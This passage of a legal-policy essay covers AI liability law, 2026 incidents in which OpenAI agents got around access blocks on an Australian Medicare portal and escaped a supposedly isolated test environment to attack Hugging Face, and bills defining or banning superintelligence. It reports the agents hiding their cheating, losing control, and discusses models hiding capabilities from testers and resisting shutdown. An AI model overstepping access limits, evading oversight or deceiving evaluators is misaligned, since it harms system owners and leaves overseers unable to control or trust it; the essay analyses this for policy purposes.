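The revised EU Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, eases that burden. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to ease negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

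Only human beings can claim compensation under the revised directive for death, injury, or damage to property or data, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company therefore cannot claim for servers that an AI agent has damaged. The directive also does not suit a model still in internal testing, because the developer has not yet placed it on the market.

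Strict liability would be victims' simplest route to compensation. Courts have traditionally applied it to activities such as blasting, which remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes care. Whether testing a frontier model belongs in that category is an open question. A court would have to weigh how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the danger, and how valuable the activity is to the community.

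### The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins

In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI entered outside systems without permission. Nothing indicates that any employee ordered them to.

The first incident took place on 18 June. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was researching public spending on medicines and visited a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of the information, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI described what the agent had accessed as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The company learned of the incident in August. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint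 that Australia heard nothing until 10 September.

The second was larger. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one in an environment it believed was isolated, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). In July the agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and about 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to California, OpenAI says it discovered that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

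The possible defendants include OpenAI's corporate entities, the executives who approved the testing and the engineers who set it up. The corporate entities are the easiest to sue because they have the money to pay damages and a claimant does not have to identify which employee made the mistake.

Computer-crime law fits these cases badly. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the offender intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. A company can be guilty through the acts of its employees and legal agents, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal agent, and the employees had only asked for research or run a test. This is a fairly clear example of the responsibility gap, though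 the stakes are much lower than in war.

Nobody has tested the point in an Australian court, although HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the Medicare access as having broken no current law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

In the United States, the legal action has been civil so far. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants still to be named. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two state laws. Bonta alleges under the unfair competition law that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its agents entered other people's systems without authorisation. He also argues that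 unsafe testing endangers the public, which he brings under the public nuisance law.

Both claims treat the attack as the foreseeable result of human decisions. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. If Bonta can prove the earlier warning signs, the second premise of the gap argument fails in this case.

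OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless, and a danger that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. If OpenAI meant that even careful laboratories cannot prevent such escapes, the argument would help it against a negligence claim but would also support strict liability.

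A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars OpenAI and anyone else who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute rules out only the simplest argument for a responsibility gap.

Hugging Face would be the natural claimant in a negligence suit, although courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. Instead, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The nonprofit may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, because the computer-access statute gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and the competition law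 requires private claimants to have lost money or property.

Florida's attorney general had already sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over ChatGPT, on grounds including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). After the break-ins became public, the attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction and cited them as evidence. Other officials have so far mostly asked for information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI, and members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman in September, according to *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026).

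Australia has focused on changing its law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting. Another is for departments to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024.

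Such an offence would answer the gap argument, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended or knew of the break-in. They would still have to persuade a court that the company's precautions were unreasonable, which is difficult while nobody agrees on which precautions are reasonable for a frontier model. The offence is only an option under study. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator able to impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese did not say directly whether the June incident would have breached the new rules.

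### When the loss is larger than the company

California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named companies would together owe up to $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can work on companies this wealthy and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

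In a catastrophe, by contrast, no company is wealthy enough to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion is considering a training run that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million, or 1% of the harm. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm of fifty times its cost. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Strict liability does not solve the problem, because it makes the company more likely to lose the case but no more able to pay.

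Compulsory insurance would help to some extent, and it would give insurers reason to inspect the developers they cover. Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has provided for nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and it now also requires them to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But insurance has limits, and insurers have little past data for pricing an AI catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the catastrophic risk while they still can. This would address developers' limited assets only if smaller accidents come first and courts can estimate how much worse they might have been.

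No form of damages deters a harm that makes a lawsuit impossible, either because the developer has collapsed or because a superintelligent system has left no claimants or courts.

An injunction avoids this defect because a court can grant one before the harm occurs. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Such an order would amount to a licensing rule for one company, and a judge would have to write it without a specialist agency or any agreed safety standard.

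## How a law can define superintelligence

A legislature that wants to restrict superintelligence must describe something nobody has built, much like a judge drafting an injunction against one company. The word itself is little help, because President Trump directed his administration in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

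A legal definition has to let a developer work out beforehand whether an act is lawful, and it has to give a prosecutor something definite to prove. A speed limit does both, because the driver can read the speedometer and a camera can record the speed. Superintelligence is harder to define this way, partly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts but can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. If the definition is based on ability, the developer may discover that a model is illegal only after training it.

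In the United States, vagueness can also make a criminal statute void. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a serious risk of injury, because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime. The court added that a standard such as "substantial risk" is generally acceptable when courts apply it to what a defendant did. A crime of building superintelligence could fall on either side of that distinction, because a court would be judging the defendant's actual conduct but might have to assess a machine that did not yet exist.

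### Four methods

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets a lower bar. One of its two alternative tests covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

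Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had set an even lower bar. Their summary dated 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the phrases "match or exceed" and "a broad range of domains or tasks". AI that companies already sell arguably matches people on a broad range of tasks, but it probably doesn't exceed them across most domains. Neither wording specifies whether to compare the AI with an average adult, a leading expert or a whole research team, and a system could easily pass one test and fail another.

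Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do, without comparing it to human intelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026, and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The definition covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The other test in the Sanders-Casar bill is also based on potential harm and covers AI with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity.

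Legislators can instead list precursor capabilities, abilities that a system would probably acquire on the way to superintelligence. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department to supervise the removal of abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, the cycle of AI building better AI. ControlAI's draft names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with people doing little more than supplying resources or following its directions. The draft would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research in which the AI influences the goals or methods, unless a human approves each major stage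 beforehand.

A law can set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a system instead of describing the system's abilities. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took this approach in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers of systems whose training took "greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations".

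S. 2938 separately defines artificial superintelligence as AI with three characteristics. It can work autonomously "for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, and it has a potential capacity to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. All three are required, so the definition excludes a system that outperforms humans but cannot alter itself. It does include a system that people can "easily" modify to have all three, so a developer could not escape the definition by selling the model without its tools.

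Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would use the definition to advise Congress on whether superintelligence is likely and how to respond, with nationalisation among the options. The bill does not forbid superintelligence, and imprecise wording does little damage when it only guides a report. It matters much more in the Sanders-Casar bill, under which some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

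### Hard cases

The table applies one example of each method to four systems that a court or regulator might plausibly have to classify.

| System | Exceeds humans across most domains (Sanders-Casar) | Can defeat the authorities (UK bill) | Has a precursor skill (ControlAI's draft) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at mathematics, useless at everything else | No | Very unlikely | No | Only if training was very large |
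| Frontier agent of 2026 that beats experts on many tests but fails elsewhere | Disputed | Probably not | Yes, if it can hack without human direction | Probably |
| Group of ordinary agents that is jointly superhuman | Only if the group counts as one AI | Possibly | Possibly, as a group | No, if each model is below the threshold |
| Small model with dangerous skills | No | Probably not | Yes, if it can use them independently | No |

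The mathematics system is the easiest to classify, and a comparison across most domains sensibly excludes it. A compute threshold might include it for no good reason. The outcome test could cover it in one unusual case, if the system found a fast way to break the encryption that the army and police depend on. ControlAI's draft could also affect how the developer trains the system, because it would require the Home Secretary to make developers manage abilities that are not precursor skills but are likely to improve those skills through shared techniques. Mathematics may be such an ability, since training a model to construct proofs could also make it better at finding flaws in software.

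The trial over the frontier agent would be the longest. The prosecutor would present the exams on which it beat experts, and the defence would present the work it cannot do. No bill specifies how to count domains, so the verdict could depend on whether medicine is one domain or fifty. The two sides would argue just as much over whether the agent can work for "long stretches of time", the wording in S. 2938. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's models could reliably handle only short pieces of the company's own research, yet its agents kept up the attack on Hugging Face for days.

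ControlAI's list of precursor skills probably covers such an agent, because OpenAI's agents apparently broke in without human direction. That makes the list too broad if the law would ban the product, but reasonable if the law would require precautions.

A group of agents can be dangerous even if none of its members is exceptional. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which fits a network of agents as well as a single model. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which fits a group badly. Even a suitable definition does not settle who built the group if one company trained the model, another wrote the software that coordinates the agents, and a customer started 10,000 copies. A compute threshold misses this case because making more copies of a model adds nothing to its training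 compute.

Compute thresholds also miss capable small models. Such a model may have learned its skills from a much larger model's answers, but normally only the compute used in its own training counts. One remedy is to set a lower threshold for models in a dangerous field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ControlAI's list covers a small model that can design a biological weapon by itself, but probably not one that only answers questions from a terrorist who directs the work. That gap is tolerable in a definition of superintelligence, since other laws can deal with weapons.

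A definition that uses a list can be too broad if one item is loosely worded. S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include one in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200. The definition only determines which kinds of incident the Energy Department must assess, so the mistake would waste officials' time but would not expose anyone to criminal penalties.

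### Can anyone prove the breach before the harm?

Lawyers object that courts could not enforce an outcome definition in time. If the crime is building a machine that can overpower the state, the only conclusive evidence is that a machine has done so, and by then the courts may no longer function. Before that, a company's lawyers can truthfully say that nobody has shown its model to be capable of it. A conscientious developer also can't work out from "do not build something that could defeat the army" which experiment to cancel. On this view, legislators should specify thresholds and capabilities that engineers can measure.

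Supporters of outcome definitions can reply that the British definition depends on what a system *can* do, so testers could let it attack a simulated government network and report the result to a court. But a successful attack on a simulation would be strong evidence only about computer networks. It would be weak evidence that the system could neutralise an army, and a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

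The law also often punishes people for creating a risk before any harm results. British courts can convict a driver of dangerous driving even if there was no crash. They ask whether the driving fell far below what a competent and careful driver would do. That standard works because jurors have spent years in cars and have a good idea of how careful people drive, but they have no comparable experience of training frontier models.

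ControlAI's draft has a more direct solution. It makes reckless development an offence and presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence if a person's activities led to a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. The prosecutor would then have to prove the improvement and that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead, both of which can be proved before any disaster.

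This solution moves the vagueness to the word "material", because an improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. It also makes the offence very broad. Under the draft, deliberately improving a model's ability to break into computers counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks could therefore commit an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, even if its model was far from superintelligent.

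Precise rules are easier to evade, however, than an outcome definition, which gives developers no specification to design around. The US federal ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, named particular rifles, listed features such as bayonet mounts, and covered magazines holding more than ten rounds. Manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling very similar rifles. A developer could likewise stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or avoid a listed skill while building a closely related one.

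The lawyers' objection therefore seems decisive against defining a serious crime by an outcome definition alone. It is much weaker if the definition only states a law's purpose, or lets a minister stop a particular project for a limited time.

### What a compute threshold measures, and for how long

The usual estimate of training compute is simple.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

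A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same text would take about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

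Thresholds at three levels would treat the larger model differently.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty in 2025 that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model exceeds this limit about six times over.
- The EU's AI Act, in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill, introduced, generally defines an advanced system by the same figure, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The model is below this level.
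- California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, as S. 2938 would if Congress passed it. The model would need about 16 times as much compute to reach this level.

The formula covers only the initial training. SB 53 also counts the later rounds in which developers refine the model. S. 2938 does not specify whether these rounds count, so two lawyers could reach different totals for the same model.

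A bigger weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Using models published between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in December 2026. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it will halve 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 times in three years, which divides it by about 23 (2 to the power of 4.5). By December 2029 the same ability would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than it took to train the 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. The ends of the confidence interval give very different results.

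| Threshold | Halving every 14 months (1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP needed in 2029) | Every 8 months (4.4 × 10²⁴) | Every 5 months (7 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the 2029 model in any of the three columns. Small developers may still need longer to build such a model than the central estimate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the historical gains depended on training at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. But METR found a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the threshold could become outdated faster than the older data imply. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each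 question, which no training threshold measures.

A legislature can let officials move the threshold. The House bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust it every year. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which could easily take longer than a halving. Annual adjustment deals with erosion better, but it gives one official considerable power over who needs permission to work. Lowering the threshold also brings more people under the law. At 4.4 × 10²⁴, it would cover ordinary models like those of 2024 as well as the dangerous ones of 2029.

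Compute is a poor definition of superintelligence, but developers know it in advance, so it is a useful trigger for inspecting what a model can do.

### Who would declare that the line had been crossed

None of these bills gives one official the power to declare, with effect for everyone, that superintelligence has arrived. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test advanced systems and report to Congress, which would have to pass another law before anyone could stop a project because of superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar department would have more power. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it could inspect powerful models before release and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. But a president would choose its secretary, and Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

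In ControlAI's draft bill, the Home Secretary would usually make the decision. The minister could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. Convicting someone of operating a superintelligent system would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. A government could therefore shut down a project without anyone establishing that it had produced superintelligence, and such a law would probably work mostly in this way. The British government does not support the bill, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Mondaq reports that the government has also rejected separate proposals for ministerial shutdown powers, arguing that Britain cannot "simply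 turn AI off".

The evidence would come mainly from tests, and the developer has reasons to want a low score. S. 2938 would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system without the developer watching, so the developer could not train the next version on the test.

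Neither measure would help much if the system deliberately performed badly. S. 2938 lists "hiding its true capabilities" as a form of scheming that the bill's tests should look for. If a system could deceive its testers, a low score would prove very little about whether it had crossed the threshold, though a high score would still be good evidence that it had.

An authority would also need the company's internal records, such as those showing how quickly its research was moving and how much of the work its models were doing. If superintelligence arrived through many small improvements, officials would probably have to work out the date from these records months afterwards. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of the delay, since it appeared about a year after the faster improvement began.

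If superintelligence arrived suddenly, the developer's employees would probably notice before any official did. ControlAI's draft would have the government set up protected channels for employees to report offences. It would also require plans for what to do if such a system "has been or is being" developed, in Britain or abroad, and officials would have to rehearse those plans every six months.

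## Banning the creation of superintelligence

A government would need such plans less if nobody built a superintelligent system. Two bills from September 2026, one American and one British, would make it a crime to build such a system.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that legal controls have to be in place before one escapes control because nobody could undo the result. They also argue that the companies able to build one are few and easy to find, and that governments can bring rival countries into an agreement or hold them back. Miotti makes most of this case on behalf of ControlAI, the nonprofit behind the British bill, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

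The best support for the claim about control comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative", and wants safety research to proceed alongside development.

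A lack of evidence that a technique works doesn't show that it will fail, so ITIF has a point. But regulators don't usually approve an aircraft just because nobody has shown that it will crash. The supporters' claim is weaker where it says "yet", because this reason for a ban disappears if researchers learn to control such systems in ten years. It therefore justifies a long prohibition but not a permanent one.

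The best-known public call for a ban on superintelligence is a short statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement is not legally binding and does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

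One argument for a ban is that superintelligence could do irreversible harm. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Alex Sobel, the British bill's sponsor, told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for keeping Anthropic's models aligned with their users' interests, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Mondaq. ITIF replies that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress on the basis of predictions. That loss would also be irreversible for anyone who dies of a disease that better AI would have cured. But a legislature can repeal a ban, and most of the delayed benefits would then arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. ITIF's objection is stronger against a pause on all advanced AI than against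 a ban on superintelligence alone, because the pause would also stop useful systems that threaten nobody.

Developers are easy to find in 2026 because frontier training takes scarce chips and very large data centres, but they will probably become harder to find every year as the compute needed falls.

The hardest objection for supporters of a ban to answer is that rival countries may not stop. ITIF predicts that China will not stop just because the United States does, and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls bans and pauses largely futile because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. To address this, Miotti proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and make agreements with others, backed by "credible deterrence"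 and Western leverage over chips.

Both think tanks' objections are strongest against a country that stops alone. In 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said something similar, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If governments think the same way, each is waiting for the others, and an agreement could help all of them. Deterrence is more troubling. R Street warns that measures against one existential risk can create another, including war, and a threat to stop a rival's project by force could provoke one.

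### The American bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that day that the bill did not yet have a number.

The ban would be permanent. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund superintelligence or any system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples of these characteristics are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

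Because that list includes deception, the bill, read literally, could outlaw models that already exist. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A company could perhaps keep such a model if it removed the forbidden ability under the supervision of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. That would be difficult because no developer has shown that it can reliably remove a model's ability to deceive.

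A separate, temporary pause would stop development of advanced systems (those at or above 10²⁵ operations) until the department was running and had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The pause has no end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president, who could end it within weeks by appointing a secretary to write weak rules or prolong it for years by leaving the department half-staffed.

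Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. HK01 adds that the state could confiscate the company's assets, and that employees who broke the law without having made the decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Dissolution threatens a very wealthy company more than a fine does. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built, which assumes that officials could still destroy it.

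The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress in 2026, and even people who worry about AI disagreed about it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

The bill's prospects improved somewhat on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, a sponsor of the House version, urged her party to make a pause on advanced AI its first priority when the new Congress opens. But the bill expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. If it passed, Trump, who wants to encourage superintelligence, could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A ban before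 his term ends in January 2029 therefore seems very unlikely unless he changes his mind.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's draft of the bill would make it a crime to develop a superintelligent system intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued.

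For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the first fine could reach £2 billion and the daily fine about £2.7 million, or £1 billion over a year. A company that expected superintelligence to earn it far more might accept those fines. But after a conviction the court would also have to confiscate the weights, training data, code and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction, which the company would find harder to ignore.

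Most of the draft concerns what comes before superintelligence.

- Designated suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving the precursor skills described earlier, for instance by filtering their training data and by not rewarding a model for hacking.
- Unsupervised automated AI research would carry the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence.

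The draft's prohibitions would bind the Crown, so they would apply to the British government as well as to companies. They would not apply to work done wholly abroad. Suppose a team in London designs a model and sends it to a data centre in Texas for training. The draft might still cover the team, because it counts work as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. If the company moved the team to Texas as well, the prohibitions would no longer apply.

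ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". Ministers would have to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspection and enforcement, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting at least twice a year, and report annually to Parliament. The bill would require them only to try, so a government that called the meetings and achieved nothing would still have complied.

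Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbench MP rather than the government, and very few such bills become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was set for 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November.

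On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists guardrails on control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but no prohibition. Its core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control, though the government has not drawn that conclusion.

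### Permanent bans, moratoriums and "pacing"

The main proposals differ in what they would stop and, even more, in what would bring them to an end.

| Proposal and status | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| American and British bans (introduced) | Superintelligence | Repeal by the legislature |
| Statement of October 2025 (a public call, not law) | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
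| Pause in the American bill (introduced) | Development at or above 10²⁵ operations | A working department and safety rules |
| Data centre moratorium, S. 4214 (introduced) | Construction of new data centres | A law that protects the public from AI's dangers |
| Open letter of 2023 (a public call, not law) | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| Pacing (voluntary, with legislation proposed) | No kind of system, but development would slow down | The companies' own judgement, unless a law sets a rule |

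A moratorium is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A date is easy to apply, but the moratorium then ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but no major developer complied. A condition fits the purpose better but gives power to whoever decides that it has been met. Under S. 4214, which Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), Congress would decide, since only new legislation would end the moratorium.

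"Pacing" means deliberately slowing development without prohibiting any kind of system. Amodei proposed it in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm able to take over the entire internet, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. Pacing was meant to give safety research and safeguards time to catch up, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Mondaq reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposals were outside evaluators placed inside companies, common international safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea.

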